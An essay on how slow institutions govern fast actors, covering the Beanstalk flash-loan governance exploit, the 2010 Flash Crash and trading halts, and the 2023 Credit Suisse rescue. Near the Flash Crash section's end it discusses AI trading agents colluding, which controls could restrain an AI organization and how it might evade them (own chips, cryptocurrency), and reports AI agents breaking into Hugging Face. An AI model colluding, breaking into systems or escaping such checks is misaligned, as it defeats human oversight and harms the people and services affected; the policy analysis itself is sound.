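The attack came at 12:24 UTC on 17 April. In one transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1.04 billion (Blockworks, *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*) and converted it into assets that Beanstalk accepted as deposits. This gave the attacker more than 78% of the vote, according to *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* by the security company CertiK. The attacker voted for proposal 18 and triggered the emergency rule, and the program transferred the treasury. The attacker then repaid the loans out of the stolen assets,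 sent $250,000 to the Ukrainian appeal and kept the rest.

The account was emptied in 13 seconds, according to Fortune's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022). The figure probably comes from the interval between blocks of transactions on Ethereum, which was about 13 seconds at the time. The vote and the theft were steps in a single transaction, which nobody can interrupt, so in practice no time passed between them, and the founders learned of the theft when they woke up.

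### How much the attacker took

Reports of the attack give figures from $76 million to $182 million. Most of the difference comes from how they account for Beans, whose price fell from about a dollar to 6.5 cents within two days.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $182 million | Everything taken from the treasury, with each Bean worth a dollar |
| $112 million | What the attacker had left after repaying the loans, with each Bean worth a dollar |
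| $77 million | The assets taken that were not Beans |
| $76 million | The 24,830 ether the attacker got away with |

The first figure is an estimate by the analytics company PeckShield, the second and fourth are CertiK's, and the third comes from the development team's statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). The first and third differ by $105 million, which is close to the face value of all the Beans in existence, about 108 million. The attacker still held about 36 million Beans afterwards, but the team destroyed them.

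Beanstalk's users lost about $182 million on paper, and the attacker gained about $76 million. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) puts the attacker's profit at more than $180 million, but that figure is the total loss.

### Slowness, inattention or a bad rule

Users could not have saved the treasury by voting faster. Even if all of them had read both proposals within an hour and opposed them, the attacker would still have won, because the borrowed deposit carried about 78% of all Stalk. A counter-proposal wouldn't have helped, because its own 24-hour wait would have ended after the theft.

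The founders could have saved the treasury without a vote. Once they learned of the theft, they used special powers over the program to pause Beanstalk and remove its voting system. If they had removed it a day earlier, proposal 18 could not have taken effect. Three people who could act immediately had seen the proposal, so slow decision-making was not the main problem.

Inattention contributed more. Halborn, another security company, writes that the proposal apparently went unnoticed, but the founders say they noticed it and misjudged it. According to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*, a user had warned in February that the rules did not account for flash-loan attacks on votes. The Publius account replied that such manipulation was no concern until Stalk could be traded. Five days before the theft, another user asked the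 founders why Beanstalk was safe from flash loans, and they discussed only price manipulation.

It was also unclear who was supposed to investigate a strange proposal. Beanstalk had about 50 contributors but no head of security, and it didn't pay outsiders for reporting flaws. When asked at the town hall, the founders said they were not Beanstalk's leaders.

The voting rule was the decisive cause, because changing it alone would have stopped the attack, even if the founders had been just as careless. The emergency rule counted votes according to what people held at that moment. In *Hack Analysis*, gmhacker.eth contrasts it with Beanstalk's ordinary route, which closed voting before a proposal could take effect. A flash loan was useless under the ordinary route because the borrower would have had to repay it before the vote ended. Only the emergency route let someone vote and carry out the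 proposal in one transaction.

The rule had been in place since launch without causing trouble. The founders explained that until the previous week, the markets where people traded Beans were too small for anyone to turn borrowed money into two-thirds of the Stalk. The attack became possible as more people put money into those markets. Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the code it had checked differed from the code the attacker exploited. The founders disputed this and said the emergency function was in the audited version.

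Speed still mattered because it meant the attacker didn't need to be rich. By CertiK's figures, the fee for borrowing the main $1 billion was $900,000, which the attacker paid out of the proceeds. Anyone who had to hold the same stake for even an hour would have needed their own money or collateral for a loan. The attacker gained the advantage by combining the vote and its execution, which left the voters no time to respond after the vote. The attacker did not complete more decision cycles than the voters did.

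### Counting votes from an earlier date

The simplest protection against flash loans is to count votes by what each person held at an earlier moment, before they could have borrowed money for the vote. Beanstalk's users adopted a version of this when they prepared to reopen it in August 2022, after nearly four months offline. Beanstalk now counts only the Stalk that a user had when voting opened and still has. The second condition prevents people from voting after they have sold their stake.

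The rule does not stop an attacker who buys votes before the counting date, and it can exclude defenders. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) examined 26 DAOs and found that most required holders to assign their votes to a delegate, or to themselves, before that date. On average, only 5% of all tokens took part in recent votes. If an attacker posts a proposal just before the counting date, holders of the other 95% may not have time to assign their votes.

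A later counting date gives defenders more time to register, but also the attacker more time to buy tokens. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes giving more weight to tokens held longer. This makes a sudden takeover harder but gives new members less say, even if they have as much at stake as existing members.

### A notice period after the vote

Beanstalk's 24-hour waiting period ended before the decisive votes existed. A notice period after approval would have put time between the vote and the theft. The table shows what a 48-hour wait might have done.

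| Time (UTC) | What happened | With a 48-hour wait after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | The attacker posts the proposals | The same |
| 17 April, 12:24 | The attacker borrows, votes, takes the treasury and repays | The attacker borrows, votes and repays, but the treasury is still full |
| Later on 17 April | The founders shut down voting, too late | The founders can shut down voting in time |
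| 19 April, 12:24 | The treasury has been empty for two days | The proposal takes effect if nobody has stopped it |

The table assumes that the attacker could withdraw the deposit to repay the loan and still have the votes count. Without that assumption, the wait would have completely prevented the flash loan attack, because the attacker repaid the loan with assets that the proposal released.

A two-day wait would still have been too short for an ordinary vote, which takes a week. Users could have passed an emergency counter-proposal if they had posted it within the first 24 hours, but they would have needed two-thirds of all Stalk, which is very hard to reach when turnout in DAOs averages 5%. The wait would mostly have helped people who could stop the proposal without a vote.

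A notice period also delays useful decisions. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that slower governance can create its own risks. For example, a public proposal to fix a dangerous flaw in a program reveals the flaw to thieves, who can exploit it until the wait ends. Beanstalk's founders included an emergency route so that they could make urgent repairs. Stock exchanges face a similar tradeoff when they halt trading, because a halt also delays honest traders.

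### A guardian who can say no

Some DAOs appoint a guardian, a person or small group with the power to cancel a proposal. Guardians can act within minutes and use judgement in cases that no rule anticipated. After the attack, Beanstalk gave this role to a group of nine people, any five of whom can act together. They carry out what users vote for, but Beanstalk's *BCM Process* requires them to check first that each proposal does what its author says. According to the voting site Goverland, they must follow the result of a vote unless a flash loan or another attack has distorted it. They can also pause Beanstalk without a vote.

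Beanstalk kept the week-long vote and the 24-hour emergency route. Its users changed which holdings count and who carries out the result, so they evidently didn't think slow voting was the problem.

Their new guardians have more than a veto, though, because only they can carry out a proposal. If five signers are away or refuse, nothing passes, and if five conspire, they can misuse a power meant to protect everyone. The signers have to tell one another their travel plans so that enough of them are always available. They were also anonymous when Beanstalk set up the group, as Beanstalk Farms (2022) explained that June, so users could not easily judge whom they were trusting. In another DAO, Wonderland, the treasury manager turned out to be a convicted criminal who had hidden his identity.

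As with a fast regulator, the power to stop actions is safer than the power to approve them. A group can limit the risk by letting guardians cancel proposals and leaving execution to the program, because a guardian who can only cancel proposals can obstruct the group but can't steal from it.

### Whether anyone is watching

None of these protections would have helped Synthetify, a project whose DAO had been inactive for months. Over two months in 2023, an attacker posted more than 20 meaningless proposals to see whether anyone would react during the seven-day votes. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition and probably would have passed even if the vote had lasted a month.

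Voters can also miss an attack when they have time to review the proposal. In May 2023, voters in a DAO called Tornado Cash approved what looked like a copy of an earlier proposal. The attacker had included a way to destroy the proposal's program and replace it with a malicious one after the vote. As with Beanstalk's blank proposal, voters had notice of the proposal but couldn't properly inspect what it would do. A notice period therefore needs a rule that the program must be public from the start and can't change afterwards. AI agents that read proposals and vote for their owners could do some of the checking at any hour, but they would also need access to the program.

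Voters can stop an attack when someone warns them, as happened at Indexed Finance, an investment project that was largely inactive by November 2023. An attacker spent ten hours buying tokens, then posted a proposal to take control of the remaining funds. One of the founders called on holders to vote against it, and they narrowly defeated it. Feichtinger and colleagues think luck played a large part, because the attacker had bought too few tokens.

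Six days after the first attack, a second attacker returned with more tokens, and the defenders could not outvote them. The day before, the defenders had posted their own proposal, which would lock the funds away forever. The second attacker bought the tokens after voting on it had begun, so those tokens didn't count in that vote, and the defenders' proposal would take effect first. Neither side wanted the money destroyed, so they negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000. The members then voted to hand control of the funds to a small group of former contributors.

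## The 2010 Flash Crash: slow regulators and fast trading machines

In the *Flash Crash* of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Beanstalk's attacker kept the money, but in this case the stock exchanges agreed after the close to cancel more than 20,000 trades. The crash is part of the longest-running case of slow public bodies governing machines that act far faster than people.

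In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the trading of shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now. Both agencies can take months to write a rule, while a trading program can react in millionths of a second. The agencies have still kept control of these markets, so the faster side does not always win.

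### Thirteen minutes of selling

Staff at the two agencies published a joint report on the crash about five months later, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary. Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in that market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

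At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

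Many of the first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and avoid holding much. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many with one another.

This activity made the selling program sell faster, because the program set its pace by trading volume. For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program sells 18,000, although no new buyer has arrived. By 2:45, waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

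At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many traders leave *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can set off the next. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the exchange had programmed its computers to pause trading whenever a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none of them. An auction then set a new opening price, and the E-mini rose by more than 40 points, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner.

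Individual shares had a second crisis just as the E-mini began to recover. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically so that staff could check whether the prices on their screens were real. Each pause was sensible, but the exchanges stayed open, so customers' orders kept arriving after most of the buyers had gone. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade on. Pausing all trading at once seems to have been much safer than letting firms pause one by one.

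### Whether five seconds ended the crash

The agencies' staffs wrote that selling pressure eased somewhat during the five-second pause, that buying interest grew and that prices then stabilized. They concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess and programs time to reset. CME Group (2010) went further and credited the pause with the rally that followed, but it was judging its own safeguard.

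The large sale continued during the recovery, so its end can't explain when prices turned. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising. The pause may therefore have mattered. But the exchange pauses trading only after an extreme move, and a price that has fallen for lack of buyers may well recover without a pause. There is no way to test whether this one would have.

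Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it, and they found little evidence that high-frequency traders changed their behaviour during the crash or the recovery. A few statistical relationships shifted after the pause, but together the changes were not significant. This counts against the idea that the fastest programs used the five-second pause to reset. High-frequency traders also could not have absorbed the sale, because they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while longer-term selling exceeded longer-term buying by about 30,000 contracts. Kirilenko's slides for *The Flash Crash* attribute the recovery to longer-term buyers who eventually stepped in. If so, the pause probably helped most by giving slower participants time to enter the market.

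Researchers also disagree about what started the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues summarize work by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who found abnormal order flow in the hours before it, which makes it less likely that the large sale was the only cause. Menkveld and Yueshen looked at the seller's own trades and found that half of its orders were designed to execute at once, contradicting the data company Nanex, which had argued that the seller never sent such orders. The exchange's owner objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume.

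A pause in trading doesn't always stop a fall in prices. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell far enough on four days to halt all American share trading, for 15 minutes each time. On three of those days it closed even lower than the level that had triggered the halt. A pause can help when buyers are temporarily missing, but in 2020 many of them had seen the news and decided that shares were worth less.

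### Rules that take months to write

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC couldn't have intervened on 6 May. They needed 12 days for a preliminary report and almost five months for the full one. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) acknowledged that trading ran in microseconds while the agencies' own data collection was not fully automated.

Regulators can't react as fast as trading machines, so they agree on thresholds in advance instead of deciding each case as it happens. Exchanges' computers then compare the market with those thresholds all day. This works only if the thresholds are set correctly. The United States already had rules for market-wide halts in 2010, but the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points without triggering one.

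Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) sets out the thresholds, adopted since the crash, for halting trading across the whole market. The halts also apply to shares traded off the exchanges, so a trader can't avoid a halt by going to a private dealer.

Individual shares now have *price bands*. According to the Federal Register (2024), a computer sets the limits by taking the average price over the previous five minutes and adding and subtracting a percentage, normally 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider limits for very cheap shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange must pause trading in it. A $40 share could no longer sell for a penny, as some shares did in 2010.

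Separate price bands take effect on 6 December 2026, when some exchanges start trading through the night. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the limits depend on the day's closing price and the last sale before 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $100 and its last sale before 7:45 p.m. is at $104, it can't trade below $80 or above $124.80 overnight.

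| Rule | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| Daytime price band | An order would trade outside the band | The trade can't go through, and a pause follows after 15 seconds at the limit |
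| Overnight price band | An order would trade more than 20% beyond the evening's reference prices | The trade can't go through, but no automatic pause follows |

Writing these rules was slow even when people agreed. The SEC approved the first pauses for single shares 35 days after the Flash Crash. The exchanges proposed the current system of bands in April 2011, and the SEC's approval appeared in the Federal Register in June 2012. The exchanges filed the overnight plan on 27 May 2026. Nobody commented on it, but approval still took 70 days, and the start date was another 123 days away.

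Overnight trading began before regulators set a common rule for its price limits. Alternative trading systems, which are venues outside the exchanges, have offered it for about three years, a New York Stock Exchange executive said in EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). Those systems already had their own 20% price limits, so the SEC was largely making an existing practice a common rule. The agency was still publishing adjustments on the Friday before the Sunday launch, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026).

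In the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges that operate the bands found no need to change the percentages. They were reviewing their own system, but the finding suggests that a threshold can stay useful for years without new decisions. The SEC has also approved the overnight bands temporarily. The exchanges must collect evidence about night trading and then propose a permanent version. This gives the exchanges and the SEC time to learn while computers apply the initial bands.

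### Why a microsecond is worth paying for

Trading halts deal with rare emergencies. On ordinary days, fast traders compete over tiny differences in time, and slower investors bear part of the cost.

Suppose Mira offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.00. Public news then raises their value to $10.02. Mira's computer tries to cancel her offer, and Sam's tries to buy the shares first. Both computers react at the same instant, but Sam's message takes four microseconds to reach the exchange and Mira's takes five.

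Most exchanges trade continuously and process messages in order of arrival. Sam therefore gets the shares for $10.00 and makes $20 at Mira's expense, although neither has learned anything about the company that the other didn't know. With a three-microsecond connection, Mira would cancel in time and save the $20. Each of them will pay for a faster link as long as it costs less than such races are worth.

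Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market for the race to trade faster. Faster traders profit even when everyone gets the same public information at the same time, because the exchange has to process one message before the others. A trader offering shares for sale will also protect herself against faster rivals by asking a slightly higher price, which every buyer pays. Buying faster equipment doesn't end the race, since a rival can do the same.

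Their remedy is the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price. Mira's cancellation almost always arrives before the auction, and then Sam gains nothing by being first. His extra microsecond matters only if the deadline falls between their two messages. A tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds, so if news arrives at a random moment, the chance of this is one in 100,000. That cuts the expected value of his advantage from $20 to a fiftieth of a cent.

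If Mira's message does miss the deadline, other buyers who know the news can bid against Sam. One will bid $10.01 and another nearly $10.02, so most of the $20 goes to Mira. Traders still compete, but on price rather than speed. Collecting offers before choosing one might also help with AI shopping agents that favour the first offer they receive.

IEX, an American stock exchange, instead delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of optical fibre about 38 miles long. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without that delay, so when a customer has asked for an order to be kept in line with the wider market price, IEX can update that order before a fast trader reaches it.

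The delay wouldn't protect Mira's ordinary fixed-price offer, because her cancellation would go through the same coil as Sam's order and still arrive one microsecond after it. Like a notice period, an equal delay for everyone helps only if somebody can use the time, and here the exchange itself uses it.

Budish and colleagues also told the CFTC that batching would probably make small flash crashes less likely, because traders like Mira could safely offer to trade more. That is plausible for a drop lasting milliseconds, but batching would have helped less on 6 May 2010, when the E-mini fell for four and a half minutes. At ten auctions a second, about 2,700 would have taken place in that time, and sellers would still have outnumbered buyers in most of them.

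### What the races cost

Ordinary market records show the trader who won a race but not those who arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange messages that also included failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

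A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. They made up about 20% of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

Each race was worth about half the smallest possible price change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on £100,000 of shares, and that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by about 17%. They estimate that races in share markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year, though this figure extrapolates from one exchange's 2015 data to very different markets.

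A small investor loses a little to these races but has no reason to enter them. A pension fund with a 20-year plan doesn't need to react within 10 microseconds, and it would gain more from a change in the rules than from a faster computer. Public bodies can make that change at their own pace. They mostly haven't, and major exchanges still trade continuously more than a decade after Budish and colleagues' proposal. Exchanges sell fast connections and data, which gives them a reason to keep speed valuable.

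### AI agents on the trading floor

The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 followed one fixed instruction. An AI agent could change its strategy as it went, which might prevent that mistake but would make its behaviour harder to predict.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI trading agents might make markets more volatile if they all reacted the same way (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She thought the agents might need new regulation. The worry is reasonable, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Price bands and trading halts should help, because they respond to price movements, whatever the cause.

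The Bank is also exploring "kill switches", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Shutting off particular trading systems would leave the market open for everyone else. This is useful against one faulty agent but risky if many have the same fault. In 2010 the worst prices for individual shares came after many automated buyers stopped at once, so a regulator who switched off many agents would probably need to halt the market too.

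Collusion is harder to catch with the existing rules. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, included collusion among the dangers of AI trading agents. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices have risen. Agents could push a share up by 1% a day without ever leaving a 5% band. Regulators would have to find the pattern in the trading records afterwards.

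These rules have had little testing against such agents so far. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said that rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they were assessing agents that could take their own jobs.

### Control of the venue

Slow regulators can govern fast traders because everyone who trades a listed American share has to use an exchange, a dealer or another venue that must follow the rules. The venue can reject an order before it has any effect, no matter how fast the trader is.

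The venue also produces an index that everyone sees and a computer can check, so a rule can refer to a 7% fall. Its records let investigators reconstruct the crash second by second and interview the firms involved.

Finally, regulated venues can cancel trades. After the close on 6 May, the exchanges decided to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. that was priced at least 60% away from the last trade before 2:40. According to the SEC, they cancelled trades in 286 securities. Cancellation gives people more time to respond, because a decision made that evening could still change the result of a trade that took microseconds.

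Canceling trades after the fact also causes problems. Someone who bought a $40 share for $10 and resold it for $30 would have had the purchase canceled, because it was 75% below the original price, but not the sale, which was only 25% below. He would then owe a share he didn't have. Traders told investigators that uncertainty about which trades would be canceled made them less willing to buy in a crisis. The SEC has since approved clearer standards for which trades to cancel.

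A centrally directed AI organization would face all of these controls when trading shares, but most of them would not apply to its other actions. It could sign private contracts, lobby officials or publish a model's weights without an exchange approving the step first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did not have to go through any venue that could have stopped them. A 7% fall in a share index can trigger a trading halt, but there is no similar measure of the harm such an organization is doing that could trigger one.

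It would escape cancellation only in some cases. A court can void a contract but can't recall a model's published weights. Even a complete record of an action isn't enough to make it reversible. Every step of the Beanstalk theft was on a public blockchain, but no authority could reverse the transfer.

To get similar control over an AI organization, a government would need to find services the organization can't do without, most obviously banking and data centres. A bank could hold large payments for a day, and a data centre could refuse to start a training run without a permit. Both checks would work at machine speed under rules that people had taken months to write, but they would fail against an organization that owned its own chips and could get paid in cryptocurrency.

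## Credit Suisse in March 2023: a direct democracy decides in a weekend

Exchanges can stop a falling market within seconds because regulators agreed on the threshold years earlier, but this works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw. In other emergencies, voting populations have long given a few people temporary authority and reviewed their decisions afterwards. The proposals to let officials suspend AI models quickly rely on the same method. Switzerland, where citizens vote on national questions up to four times a year, used this method in March 2023 to arrange the merger of its two largest banks in a weekend.

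### Hamilton's case for one executive

In *Federalist 70* (1788), one of the essays urging New York to ratify the American constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued for giving executive power to a single president. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" mark the work of one man far more than the work of a larger group. He preferred a large legislature for making laws, because he thought it was better at deliberating and winning public confidence.

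Hamilton thought haste usually did harm in a legislature, because disagreement there brings out objections and restrains the majority. Once a law had passed, he wanted it carried out quickly. He saw little use in arguing about how to do so, and he thought delay could be disastrous in a war. He also thought the public could hold one president responsible more easily than a committee, whose members can blame one another.

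His essay mentions the Roman republic, which repeatedly appointed dictators in emergencies. By custom a dictator served at most six months. The limit held for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and Julius Caesar later took it for life.

Switzerland gives executive power to a Federal Council of seven members who decide together, the kind of arrangement Hamilton opposed. The council still decided in a weekend. So a population can act quickly without a single ruler if it has a group small enough to meet at short notice and with few others to consult.

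### The run on the bank

Credit Suisse had lost its customers' confidence through years of scandals and losses. Several American banks got into trouble in early March 2023, and on 15 March Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money. Customers withdrew billions of francs within days. The Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, lent Credit Suisse 50 billion francs on 16 March. The loan was of little use, according to SwissCommunity, a site for Swiss citizens abroad.

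A bank run leaves very little time, because a depositor who withdraws early gets all her money and one who waits may not. According to IFLR's *Takeover of Credit Suisse by UBS*, the deal had to be ready before Asian stock markets opened on Monday 20 March. The authorities had about 55 hours from the close of trading in Zurich on Friday. Swiss citizens who oppose a new law get 100 days just to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a vote on it.

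### What a few people decided by Sunday evening

The constitution lets the Federal Council issue emergency ordinances without parliament to protect the country's interests or prevent serious disorder. The Council issued one on Thursday 16 March and amended it on Sunday 19 March.

The Federal Council's *Safeguarding financial market stability* (2023), published that Sunday, sets out the financial measures. The central bank could lend Credit Suisse more than its ordinary rules allowed, and had a right to be repaid before certain other creditors if Credit Suisse went bankrupt. The government guaranteed these extra loans, up to 100 billion francs. It also promised UBS, the buyer, up to 9 billion francs towards losses on Credit Suisse assets that were hard to value. The Federal Council (2023) explained to parliament ten days later that UBS would bear the first 5 billion of those losses. If UBS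 lost 12 billion, for example, the government would pay 7 billion.

A merger like this normally needs two-thirds of the votes at each company's shareholder meeting, and shareholders must first have time to read the documents. The amended ordinance let the banks skip both votes. *Merger of Credit Suisse and UBS*, a notice to investors, records that the finance ministry, the central bank and the financial regulator, FINMA, had asked both banks to sign the merger agreement. Credit Suisse's shareholders got one UBS share for every 22.48 of their own, worth about 3 billion francs in total.

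A single sentence in the amendment, Article 5a, also allowed FINMA to order *AT1 bonds* written off. These bonds pay high interest because the bank can cancel the debt under certain conditions. FINMA gave the order the same day, and bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs became worthless. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but here the shareholders kept 3 billion francs.

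The only body outside the executive that had to agree was the Finance Delegation, six members of parliament who can approve urgent spending on parliament's behalf. It held an extraordinary meeting that Sunday and approved both guarantees (Finance Delegation, 2023). They totalled 109 billion francs, more than the federal government spends in a year. UBS would not buy Credit Suisse unless it received its guarantee, so the six members could have stopped the rescue, which nobody who reviewed it later could do.

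The plan achieved its immediate purpose. Central bank lending peaked at 168 billion francs, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Switzerland*, from a collection of case studies on financial crises. Credit Suisse repaid the guaranteed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up its own guarantee in August without making a claim.

### Parliament votes no

Parliament met to consider the guarantees on 11 April. The upper house approved them, but the National Council, the lower house, rejected them in a late-night session. The next day, the upper house passed an amended version to seek a compromise (Reuters, *Credit Suisse rescue package rejected by Swiss parliament*, 2023). The National Council rejected that too, by 102 votes to 71, according to the Associated Press (2023).

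Parliament's rejection of the guarantees did not change the rescue. The government had already signed an agreement with the central bank and given UBS its assurance. A week later, the Federal Council (2023) noted that parliament had debated the guarantees on the understanding that rejecting them would have no legal effect. The finance ministry told DW that the Finance Delegation's approval had been binding (*Swiss parliament symbolically rejects Credit Suisse rescue*, 2023).

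UBS did not complete the takeover until 12 June, so the two banks were still separate when parliament voted. But the response window had closed early because outsiders had already relied on the government's promises. If parliament had somehow cancelled the guarantees, depositors would probably have started withdrawing their money again.

For the same reason, the 102 votes are weak evidence of what the National Council would have done on 19 March. In April its members could reject an unpopular rescue without putting the bank at risk, whereas rejecting it three weeks earlier might have closed the bank.

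### The inquiry

In June both houses of parliament set up a commission of inquiry (PUK, in its German initials), only the fifth in the country's history. The PUK (2024) published its 569-page report in December 2024, 21 months after the rescue. The commission blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the collapse and credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. It also criticised FINMA for letting the bank count more capital than the ordinary rules allowed, and found that ministers and officials had shared too little information before the crisis.

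By then the inquiry could affect only future crises. The merger left Switzerland with one global bank, UBS, which would be even harder to rescue. The Federal Council has since proposed that such banks fully cover their stakes in foreign subsidiaries with their own capital. It says this would fix a weakness that mattered greatly in the Credit Suisse crisis. In practice, the rule would affect only UBS.

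UBS (2026) questions whether the proposed rules are proportionate and writes that later reviews, including FINMA's, confirmed that the authorities could have wound up Credit Suisse instead. This claim helps UBS argue that the existing rules were adequate, but if the claim is right, the government had a real choice that weekend between two irreversible plans. Such a choice is best debated before a run begins. One shareholder told the Swiss courts that the government should have acted in autumn 2022.

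### The courts and the cancelled bonds

About 3,000 bondholders challenged FINMA's order in some 360 cases. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided one of them and revoked the order. Its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) explains that the bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a specified event, which had not happened. Credit Suisse still had enough capital, and the government's help dealt with its shortage of cash.

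The judges also held that taking so much property required a clear basis in law. Article 5a didn't provide one, because it was unconstitutional in several respects.

No one has got their money back yet, because the court revoked the order but left the question of repayment for later. FINMA announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, according to Finadium's *FINMA to appeal Swiss court ruling that CS AT1 write-downs lacked legal*. *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court, the lower court, then suspended all the other bond cases. FINMA's appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, three years and seven months after the write-off, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). Bondholders who sued Switzerland in New York lost an appeal there in July, according to Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026).

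Lawyers disagree about the October 2025 ruling. Chervet and Schank (2026), in *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat*, report that legal journals have criticised it for months as too formalistic. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* takes the opposite view, based on the judges' account of that week, in which ministers, the regulator and UBS were so closely entangled that the rule of law suffered.

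The Supreme Court has so far sided with the government in related cases. On 7 October 2025 it dismissed the claim of the shareholder who thought the government had acted too late. He had invested 149,900 francs and received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 Credit Suisse shares (Bundesgericht, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). The court published its reasons eleven months later. In them it accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed in March 2023, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026).

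In October 2026 the Supreme Court also approved the government's cancellation of bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). A lower court had held that the government could suspend the bonuses during the rescue but not cancel them. The Supreme Court thought this reading of the law was too narrow. Bilanz sees the judgment as a boost for the government, but the bond case involves much stronger property rights and a different legal provision.

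| Reviewer | Time after the rescue | Decision | What the reviewer could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Delegation | Same day | Approved the guarantees | The rescue itself |
| National Council | 24 days | Rejected the guarantees | Nothing in the rescue |
| PUK | 21 months | Criticised earlier supervision | Future laws and supervision |
| Federal Administrative Court | 30 months | Revoked the bond write-off | Who bears a loss of 16.5 billion francs, subject to appeal |
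| Federal Supreme Court | 43 months | Upheld the bonus cuts | Former managers' pay |

The courts acted much later than parliament but could still change more, because they can order payments years afterwards, although they can't bring back Credit Suisse.

### Did autocracies act faster against Covid-19?

The first wave of Covid-19 allows a wider comparison because almost every government had to decide within a few weeks whether to close schools and keep people at home.

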